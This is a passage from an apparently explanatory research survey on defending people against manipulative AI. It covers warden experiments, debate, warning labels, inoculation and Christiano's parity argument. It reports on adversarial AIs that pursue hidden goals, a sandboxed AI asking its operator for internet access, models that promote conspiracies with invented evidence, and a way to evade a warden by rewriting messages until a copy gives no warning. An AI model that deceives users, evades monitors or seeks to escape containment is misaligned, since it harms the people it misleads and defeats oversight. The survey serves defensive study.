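Provenance tracing would do better. A good tracer would follow the citation and find that the study had assumed the figure, though a crude one would find the number 100 in the study and approve it. Community notes would help only if the charity had also used the figure in public, because nobody else received this version of the message. The rhetoric highlighter would probably mark "short-sighted" and perhaps the deadline. It would probably miss the absence of counterarguments, because there is no text to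 mark. A predictor with a good model of the teacher might warn that the message would be unusually persuasive to her, which is the closest any of these tools comes to detecting the 4,000 drafts.

The briefing would give her opposing arguments and explain how the bequest would affect her nieces. The reflection coach might ask whether she had wanted to do this a week ago, but if the message has already changed what she wants, she may sincerely answer that she hadn't thought about it properly until now. The guardian angel would notice that she was about to sign a will late on Thursday night and suggest that she wait and call her lawyer. This may be the most useful help, because it doesn't depend on judging the argument.

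If the sender drops the false figure, the insult and the deadline, and asks only that she care more about future people, most of these defenses have nothing to detect. There is no signature to delay, because the change is in her beliefs. Only the effect predictor and the briefing could still help.

### Advising or blocking

When a tool detects a suspicious message, it can warn the user and leave the message visible, or it can hide the message. Most of the designs favor warning. Kang and colleagues promise that Vigil never removes content unilaterally and that the user can undo any change with one click. But Vigil also has an automatic mode, which covers each new item on the page until the AI has rewritten or hidden it. The user chooses to turn this mode on, but she then has to restore the original to judge what the AI objected to.

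Some designs fall in between. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cartoon dog that sits beside a chatbot conversation and barks when it detects manipulation. In one version the user can dismiss the warning, and in another she must write a reply before continuing. Neither version hides or alters what the chatbot wrote.

Advice fails if the user ignores it or if the message sways her anyway. Blocking the message avoids both problems but makes the tool's mistakes much harder to notice. If a tool that only gives advice raises a false alarm, the user can read the message, see that it is harmless and trust the tool less next time. Kang and colleagues tuned Vigil to report fewer techniques because, they argue, false alarms damage trust more than missed detections do. If a tool blocks a harmless message, the user never sees it, so she has no reason to complain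 and the developers have less reason to improve the tool.

The case for blocking is strongest when the AI can verify the problem and the user would almost certainly agree, as with a forged sender or a request for her bank password. It is much weaker for a moral argument, because an AI that blocks one has in effect answered the question for her. A reasonable default would be to block fraud, advise on arguments, and keep a list of everything it blocks for her to inspect.

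Even scam screening blocks some honest callers. Gwern discovered the great-aunt's arrangement when phoning to ask about borrowing her driveway. Her voicemail was full every time, and Gwern learned why only by calling the daughter. A stranger with an equally honest reason to call could not have done that.

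## Does an AI adviser protect people in experiments?

Several research teams have given people an AI adviser during conversations with a manipulative AI, then measured what those people decided or believed. The adviser usually helped, often a great deal. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak et al.) is the most informative of these experiments because it also measured the adviser's effect on honest conversations.

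### The warden experiment

The set-up involves a *target*, an *adversary* and a *warden*. The target is the person making a decision. The adversary is an AI system told to pursue a hidden goal while staying in character. After each of the adversary's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the target a note with a risk level, a short explanation and one concrete suggestion. The warden can't see the adversary's private reasoning or block its messages. In the honest conversations, an agent with no hidden goal replaces the adversary and helps with the same task.

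The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary commercial model given about a page of instructions. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and stronger model.

Each of the 120 participants went through four scenarios in random order, chatting for 9 to 11 turns in each. Two of the four, chosen at random, used the honest agent, so that participants couldn't assume the AI was against them. Some participants had a warden in every scenario and the rest never had one. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and methods in advance so that they couldn't pick the most favorable analysis afterwards.

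| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden on honest conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points (not significant) | Took discussion of tradeoffs for steering |
| File access | The user's whole home folder, for a simple website project | 39 points | Led people to offer single files instead of a folder |
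| Board pitch | A bold plan that was likely to pay less than the safe one | 38 points | Moved people toward the better plan |
| Investment | A fund that earned the broker a high fee | 45 points | Cast suspicion on sound advice about expected returns |

The researchers had predicted a fall in every scenario, and the evidence was strong in three of them. The 19-point difference in the hiring scenario could be due to chance, because each scenario had only about 30 adversarial conversations with a warden and 30 without.

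With a warden, the adversary still succeeded 30.4% of the time overall, down from 65.4% without one, but manipulation probably didn't cause all of those successes. Some people would have chosen the weaker candidate or the expensive fund anyway, and the study counted those choices as successes too.

### How common manipulation has to be

The 8.6-point loss in honest conversations was largest in the hiring and investment tasks. In one conversation, the honest hiring consultant raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant expressed a preference for them. The warden told the participant that the consultant was "aiming to unseat your decision", although a good colleague would have raised the same doubts at that moment. In the investment task, participants' stated goal was to maximize their returns, and the honest broker talked about expected returns. The warden treated this as possible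 manipulation, which reinforced the fears of people who were already worried about the worst case. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, so they had little reason to discount its mistakes.

The rough figure of one manipulative conversation in five, at which the warden's gains and losses cancel out, comes from a simple formula that can also handle unequal stakes. Suppose that a share *p* of a user's conversations is manipulative and the rest are honest. In 100 conversations, the warden prevents 35.0 × *p* bad decisions and causes 8.6 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

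*p* = 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.20

Few people's conversations with a mainstream assistant are likely to be 20% manipulative, though messages from strangers asking for money might be.

This threshold assumes that wrongly resisting honest help is as bad as being manipulated, which is rarely true. If being manipulated is *r* times as bad, the threshold becomes 8.6 / (35.0 × *r* + 8.6). For example, giving an intruder access to every file on a computer is much worse than spending a minute picking out the right files. If it is ten times worse, the warden is worth using once 2.4% of conversations are adversarial. For someone weighing moral arguments, missing a good argument could be worse than being manipulated, since she may get many chances to resist a bad argument but only one to hear an important good one. If missing the good argument is ten times worse than being manipulated, the threshold rises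 to 71%.

The 8.6-point loss is uncertain because the researchers treated the harm to honest conversations as an exploratory question and had only about 120 honest conversations with a warden and 120 without. If about 80% of the honest conversations ended well, chance alone could have moved the measured loss by about 10 points in either direction. A true loss of 18 points would put the equal-cost threshold at 34%. A true loss near zero would put it near zero, making the warden worth having in almost any setting. The threshold also assumes that the user can't tell which conversations deserve a warden. A user who can tell could turn it on for unsolicited messages and do better than leaving it always on or always off.

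### Simulated conversations

To test more variations than they could with people, Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench, a benchmark in which language models play all the roles. It has 14 scenarios, including the four from the human experiment. In others, a salesperson sells a charity a subscription it doesn't need, a senior doctor presses a hospital to move a board member's spouse up the queue, and an AI in a sealed test environment asks its operator for internet access.

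The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations. The main comparison covered seven families of models, with the strongest model in each family as the adversary and the weakest as the target. The warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also cut the honest agent's success rate by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than in the human experiment. If blocking an honest agent is as harmful as letting an adversary succeed, these figures imply that the warden helps on balance only when more than about 40% of conversations involve an adversary.

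In the simulations, the adversary succeeded 13.5% of the time when the warden was no more capable than the target, and 10.8% of the time when the warden was as capable as the adversary. Almost all the benefit came from having any warden at all, which should help users who can't afford the best model. The human experiment gives this some support, since its warden was also the weaker system.

The adversary's success was 23 points higher when the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky than when it could explain the problem and suggest a response. Telling the target in advance to be skeptical, with no warden, worked better than some wardens and worse than others.

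Simulated targets provide weaker evidence than people do. A single model tends to make the same choice repeatedly, so 1,000 conversations with it are closer to one person's answers than to 1,000 people's. When Wachowiak and colleagues compared models with people in the same four scenarios, no single model predicted people's decisions well, and averaging several models helped only partly. The models also followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did when facing an adversary. Tests on models could therefore overrate a weak warden, because a person might ignore a clumsy warning that a model would follow. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend the benchmark for comparing wardens but say it can't replace estimates of how easily people are manipulated.

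### Other warnings during a conversation

The largest recent test with people is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing their money. The AI had a hidden aim of moving each person toward a harmful belief. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labeled each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure involved, and users could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the motive behind it. People moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

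This experiment comes close to testing what warnings could achieve if detection were perfect. The manipulative AI chose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. No real defender would have that information. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text, they largely failed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two of the researchers was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a sample of 100 replies. Agreement between an AI classifier and the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11. The experiment also had no honest adviser, so it didn't measure how much good advice people would have rejected after the same warning.

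Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their barking cartoon dog with a real detector. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to use a manipulative tactic at ten points. At one point, it warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative. People went along with the chatbot at 71.7% of these points without the dog, and at 53.7% when the dog gave warnings they could dismiss. The share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. When people had to type a reply to each warning before continuing, they went along 63.0% of the time. With only 30 people in each group, the researchers couldn't tell whether that rate differed from the rates with no warnings or with dismissible ones.

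In the group with warnings people could dismiss, the dog missed about one of the ten planned tactics per person and raised about four alarms where the researchers had planned no tactic, so roughly a third of its alarms were false by that standard. This experiment had no honest chatbot either.

Both studies suggest that people can resist manipulation without identifying it. Four-fifths of Poonsiriwong's participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they had a button for it, and the warnings that changed their choices did not make them flag more. With DISARM, fewer than 5% of users' messages challenged the AI's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance. DISARM's users did rate the advice as more biased, so they had taken in the warnings. But some of the protection may come from general caution rather than a better understanding of what is wrong with a particular message. Such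 caution would also make people resist honest advice, which fits the losses in the warden experiment.

Timing and repetition may matter too. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment on scam calls in which some participants received one alert, when the caller brought up financial information, and others received AI predictions of the caller's next words at every stage. The single alert had no detectable effect compared with no alert, while the repeated warnings had a stronger and more lasting effect. The researchers had told all participants that the call might be a scam, so warnings might do more for people who aren't already suspicious.

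All of these tools depend on a detector, and detectors vary widely. *Beyond Detection* (2026) compares language models as defenders against AI-written social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving up information or access). One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, never intervened during the live conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often intervened before the attacker had asked for anything. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly diagnosed a breakdown of trust in 53 legitimate conversations and intervened in 19 of them. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 23 persuasion techniques. The models were good at finding appeals to authority and fear but bad at finding red herrings (irrelevant points that distract from the question) and attacks on someone's reputation, for which several models had a combined accuracy score below 0.20 out of 1.

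Training an AI adviser on a particular kind of attack can help. SCRIPTMIND reports a false positive rate of 0.02 for a model trained on scam scripts, compared with an average of 0.24 for commercial models. But misleading moral arguments may not follow recognizable scripts the way scams do.

### Two AIs arguing in front of a person

A second AI can also help by arguing the other side, rather than commenting on one side's case as a warden does. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

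*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Over 896 sessions, the participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. In half of the sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question them. In the other half, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

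A lone adviser could do more damage than is clear from the averages. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges who began with the right one still had it at the end only 49.3% of the time, and those with mainstream views only 39.5%. The others lost it within about 11 minutes. Among mainstream judges, only about 9% of debate sessions ended in a change from right to wrong, compared with 23% of sessions with a lone adviser. Among skeptical judges, the debate's advantage was small enough to be chance.

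In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technical subjects. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only somewhat better than guessing, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

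Combining several people's judgments helped more. Accuracy reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the votes of judges who had read the debate, giving more weight to confident judges. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Their results with AI judges suggest that the success of weak wardens may not extend to judging debates. After reading the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Noticing that a broker is pushing too hard is evidently easier than working out which of two good arguments is right. A weak model may help with the first task but do harm on the second, and a person deliberating about a difficult question needs help with both.

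A fact-checker can't fix a one-sided message in which every statement is true. Debate addresses this problem directly, because the opposing debater has a reason to supply what the message left out. But in these experiments one debater always defended the right answer, while on a moral question both assigned positions could be wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

A brief debate may not be enough to help people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences and gave them different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people two opposing write-ups, like a debate without replies, did not help, though people may have ignored them.

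People were most accurate, at 73.3%, when they saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did not do significantly better than people working alone. People who saw everything did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Participants who saw a model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

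A warden tells its user that the risk is high and what to do about it, and people tend to follow such verdicts whether or not they are correct. If a warden showed only the missing evidence, users might reject honest help less often. It might also protect them less, since the simulated targets needed explanations and advice as well as an alarm to resist well. None of these experiments tested an evidence-only warden on people facing a manipulator.

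Which kind of help works also depends on how practiced the user is. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had become more practiced, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the combination of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than people working alone.

### Short tasks with known answers

To score a choice as manipulated or sensible, researchers had to know in advance which candidate was stronger or which belief was harmful. The 8.6-point loss, and the threshold that follows from it, depend on that knowledge. If a warden makes the retired teacher less willing to leave her money to future generations, nobody can score this as a success or a failure without first settling the question she is trying to answer. Experimenters could ask her later whether she endorsed the warden's influence, but none of these studies did anything like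 that over a period of years.

Most of the experiments also ended within an hour, so they could not measure how the effects change over time. A warning may become less effective as people get used to it, or users may come to trust a warden more as it proves reliable. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news from fake. AI help raised their accuracy by 21% while they had it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%.

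Finally, the adversaries were not prepared for a defender. Wachowiak and colleagues gave their adversary a hidden goal and a few lines of instructions, but did not train it to get past the warden. Since the warden was a model anyone can use, a serious attacker could run a copy and rewrite each message until the copy gave no warning.

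## How well do warnings, training and corrections protect people?

A live defensive AI has to read every message as it arrives. Other defenses, such as a warning before the conversation, a short training course beforehand or a correction afterwards, cost much less. The live AI is worth its cost only if it does something they can't.

### Labels and warnings

The simplest warning tells people they are dealing with an AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. The label seems to have almost no effect on a chatbot's influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. It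 made no significant difference whether the researchers credited an expert AI, a human expert or nobody.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label in live conversations the week before the European rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label added little information, since at least 98% of those who didn't see it knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more.

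A warning can also work when nobody knows the chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Their warning was a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants then discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

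The warning cut attitude change by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. But the shift was fairly small even without the warning, and when Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points, the warning's effect was about 2 points out of 100. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance.

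Warnings have done much less in other settings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. Without any notice, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% when they were warned in advance and each promoted book was labeled "Sponsored". The difference was not statistically significant. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but it did not detectably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

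One possible explanation is that people need some way to act on a warning. Someone discussing housing policy can think of the other side's arguments. A shopper choosing among unfamiliar books has little to argue with. The shoppers in the study also had little reason to resist, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books they had promoted, most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still wanted it. Flattery may be hard to resist for a different reason. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people readily believe flattery works on others but doubt it works on them. A warning that would help the retired teacher with an argument about population statistics might therefore not help her resist a message saying that generous people like her care about the future.

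### Whether warnings also block good arguments

Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning also makes people resist accurate information. Their political topics have reasonable arguments on both sides, so there is no way to tell how much of the attitude change the warning prevented was justified. The small change in trust is only indirect evidence of whether it does, since people can trust AI in general and still discount a sound argument from it.

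The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another group as a debate. Neither change substantially weakened the AI's effect. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments did. These results are consistent with warned people still responding to strong evidence, as one would hope.

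But each of those groups had only about 130 people, and the researchers designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect. They could easily have missed a warning that blocked a quarter of the justified belief change. The notice was also milder than Orchinik and Rand's, because it disclosed the AI's aim without suggesting that the AI might be biased or manipulative.

Accusing an AI of bias may make people less receptive to accurate corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told some participants that an AI was politically biased before it challenged their misconceptions. Those participants found it less persuasive, trusted chatbots less, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A manipulator could exploit this by warning people against an honest adviser.

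### Training people in advance

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people how persuasive AI works. Their tutorial, LLMimic, is a roughly 15-minute game in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and pick the replies that earn the highest reward. Some examples show how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

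In the experiment, 274 people either played the game LLMimic or watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then asked them to donate to charity, pressed them for money without naming a cause, or recommended a hotel. Playing LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people would otherwise have agreed, about 37% would agree after playing. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result only just reached statistical significance and the money was imaginary.

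LLMimic lowered the success rates of both the charity appeal and the malicious request, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build a general resistance. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than those who hadn't ($72 compared with $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 compared with $61). These groups were small, so the differences are only suggestive.

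Much of this training is based on *inoculation*, an idea the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. People first see a weakened version of a misleading argument, usually with a warning and a rebuttal, so that they can practice resisting it before they meet the full-strength version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 90-second videos about manipulation techniques ran as YouTube ads and reached about 5.4 million people. The paper also cites a 2010 review by Banas and Rains, who found that inoculation protects people even against arguments it didn't cover. That is useful against propaganda, but people who are deliberating could end up resisting good arguments that the training never mentioned.

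The protection fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants in total, that followed people for up to a month. A written message about the scientific consensus on climate change had an initial effect of 0.74 standard deviations, which fell to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Bad News, a game in which players learn six misinformation techniques by using them, had an initial effect of 0.78. After nine days it was 0.24, too small to distinguish from zero. A short video had a weaker initial effect but kept about 78% of it after 29 days.

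How well people remembered the lesson best predicted how long it protected them. A follow-up video that repeated the content after nine days restored the full effect, while one that only reminded people of the threat did little. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier experiment in which a game's benefit wore off within two months, but lasted three months if people took repeated tests. So people deliberating for decades would need refreshers throughout.

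Researchers also disagree about whether inoculation makes people better judges or just more suspicious. Suppose someone believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before inoculation, and 60% and 20% afterwards. She now believes half as many false headlines, but she is no better at telling true from false. If 90 of every 100 headlines she sees are true, she now believes two fewer false headlines and 18 fewer true ones per 100.

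Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with a method that separates better judgment from greater suspicion of all news. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, are much more critical of Bad News, the most popular game. They cite an earlier reanalysis in which it made players more suspicious of all news in nearly every study but improved their judgment in only two. One of those two used different headlines before and after the game, so the later ones may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that test with 150 Indian participants and varied which headlines came first, judgment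 did not improve. Their criticism concerns the game, so the evidence for videos may be stronger.

Whoever writes an inoculation must also decide in advance what people should resist, which is relatively easy for fake experts or invented quotations. But somebody would be steering the teacher if they gave her a weakened argument for helping future people, and a rebuttal, before she had heard the strong version. This is milder than isolating her from the argument, but it could still leave her with a mistaken view.

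### When an AI argues for something false

People would need less protection if false claims were much harder to argue for than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

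In the first experiment, the AI was a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed through further training. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o produced similar results (11.9 and 12.9 points) and nearly always agreed to promote the theory. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either experiment. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. Large shifts in belief, however, were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

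After the AI had promoted a theory, a second AI told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, a similar follow-up left the effect of honest debunking intact, so corrections did not simply reverse any effect the first AI had on belief.

These were close to ideal conditions for a correction, because it came immediately, while the participants were still paying attention, and the researchers knew which claims were false. A real victim may never learn that someone has misled them. Rebutting false claims also does little against a message that is one-sided but accurate.

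In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one remained at 11.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect, largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

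The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude had the largest effect, although it made the fewest false claims (41%, compared with more than 80% for the other two). GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists being used this way, but most of the leading models tested did not resist.

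Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, both toward false beliefs and away from them. Lowering someone's trust in AI might therefore protect them from falsehoods but also make them harder to correct.

### Defenses an attacker can remove

An instruction to be accurate works only if the person running the model leaves it in place. An attacker can delete it, choose a more compliant model, or remove a model's safeguards with further training, as in the first of these experiments. Disclosure of intent also depends on the operator. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show people the chatbot's real instructions because they ran it themselves, and they point out that what an operator discloses can be misleading.

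Rules of this kind can still make manipulation less effective by forcing attackers to hide their aim. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to conceal its aim, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. But people were worse at identifying which books the chatbot had promoted, and 40.7% is still about twice the share expected by chance.

Listeners can use a general warning, training or a correction from their own AI without the attacker's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand's warning is especially easy to give, and it reduced political persuasion by about the same proportion as the warden reduced manipulated choices, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. A live adviser has the advantage of knowing what the persuader has just said. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also briefed some participants on manipulative tactics before the experiment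 with the cartoon dog. The briefing did not significantly reduce how often participants went along with the chatbot, but live warnings that they could dismiss did. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the briefing.

Unlike a fixed warning, a live adviser could also, in principle, stay silent when a message is honest, though the warden's false alarms show that this is difficult in practice. The teacher could put Orchinik and Rand's paragraph at the top of every message she receives, but it would cast the same doubt on a careful philosopher as on the Far Horizon Trust. It might also stop working as she got used to it, a risk Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list for their own disclosure.

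## Could an equally capable defender recognize every manipulation?

Better models might avoid many of the missed attacks and false alarms in the experiments with AI advisers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a defender as capable as the attacker should be able to recognize a manipulative message, because the defender can foresee any effect of the message that the attacker can. This *parity argument* is the main theoretical reason to expect defense to keep up as AI systems improve.

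Christiano made the argument in 2021, in the comments under his short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, people hand more and more of the economy and their own protection to AI systems they no longer understand. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, asked what stops the people in the story from going collectively insane while nations, political factions and individuals aim AI propaganda at each other. Christiano answered that their AI systems would keep most of them from ever seeing this propaganda. Dai doubted that anyone could manage this without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs.

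### The parity argument

Christiano thinks it takes about as much sophistication to recognize a manipulative message as to produce one. If an attacker can work out that a message will probably get him to do something, for a reason he would not endorse, a defender of similar ability can work out the same thing and warn him or make allowances for it. This is clearest when the attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, because the defender can make the same prediction about the message that arrives. Christiano also expected to ignore most messages from strangers. Automated systems would read the rest first and tell him what effect each one was meant to have, and many senders would have put down a deposit or accepted legal liability.

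The Far Horizon Trust's letter to the teacher is the best of 4,000 drafts. Her adviser never sees the other 3,999, but if it can simulate her as well as the trust can, it can predict how much the letter is likely to persuade her. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, the best of 4,000 will be about 3.6 standard deviations more persuasive than the average draft. Fewer than one unselected letter in 6,000 would be that persuasive, and choosing from more drafts would make the trust's letter stand out even more.

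Dai then described a slower attack. He might tell his AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name for as long as it took to get Christiano to adopt some ideology and begin spreading it to his friends. The assistant would try to avoid setting off Christiano's defenses. Dai asked how those defenses would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about morality, and he asked for an example of a sentence they might show Christiano.

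Dai had in mind an AI that imitates a normal philosophical discussion and steers it toward a chosen conclusion. Christiano's first answers covered simpler attacks. If a message would lead him to a false belief, the defender could explain the error, and if it contained a threat, the defender could help him follow whatever policy he had chosen for threats.

### Why the attacker can't steer the estimate

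Christiano replied with a simple case. Let *X* be the judgment the teacher would reach after an ideal process of reflection, for instance about what share of her estate should go to helping future people. Nobody can run that process, so she reaches an actual judgment, *X′*, by reading and talking to people. Her AI observes *X′* and acts on *X″*, its best estimate of *X*. An attacker who wants to raise *X″* sends her a message, *M*, designed to distort *X′*.

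Christiano claims that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push *X″* in any direction that it can foresee. He leaves out the derivation, which is short. Write *I* for the attacker's information and E[*X* | *I*] for the average value of *X* given that information. This average is also the AI's estimate before the message arrives. The attacker chose *M* using only *I*, so the choice of *M* tells the AI nothing new about *X*. When the AI then sees the teacher's judgment, it may revise its estimate up or down. But the average of its possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the estimate it already had:

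E[*X″* | *I*, *M*] = E[*X* | *I*, *M*] = E[*X* | *I*]

*M* does not appear in the last expression, so the attacker's forecast of *X″* is the same whichever message the attacker sends. If the attacker could foresee that *X″* would rise, the AI could foresee it too and would already have raised its estimate.

Suppose the AI estimates *X* at 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the teacher's judgments of *X* have a random error with the same standard deviation. If nobody interferes and she settles on 50%, the AI should give her judgment and its own estimate equal weight and arrive at 40%. Now suppose a message pushes every reader up by exactly 20 points, so she settles on 70%. The AI subtracts the 20 points and still arrives at 40%.

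Real messages affect some readers more than others. If the push averages 20 points but has a standard deviation of 20, the teacher's judgment is a much poorer guide to *X* even after the subtraction, so the AI should give it only one-sixth of the weight and arrives at about 33%. The attacker has made her thinking count for much less, though it hasn't gained a predictable push in its own direction. Christiano notes this loss of information. It would suit an attacker who wanted to stop her from influencing the result, and it would be a serious loss for anyone who values her reflection.

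The result also protects only the AI's estimate. The teacher still believes 70%, and an AI that follows her instructions will help her write a will based on that estimate. Christiano concedes that an AI's deference to its user is quite different from treating her judgment as evidence. Few people would accept an adviser that quietly acted on 33% after they had said 70%. The adviser could tell her that the letter had probably raised her estimate by about 20 points, but her protection would depend on whether she believed it.

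He also concedes that nobody has defined the ideal process. It may be something people do together rather than alone, which would make it harder to say when a message has led someone away from it.

### Twenty replies that lean one way

In the discussion Dai described, every line could have come from a sincere person. Christiano suggested a simple model in which the attacker drafts a few natural replies at each turn and sends the one that moves the reader furthest toward its conclusion. The errors accumulate even though each reply looks normal.

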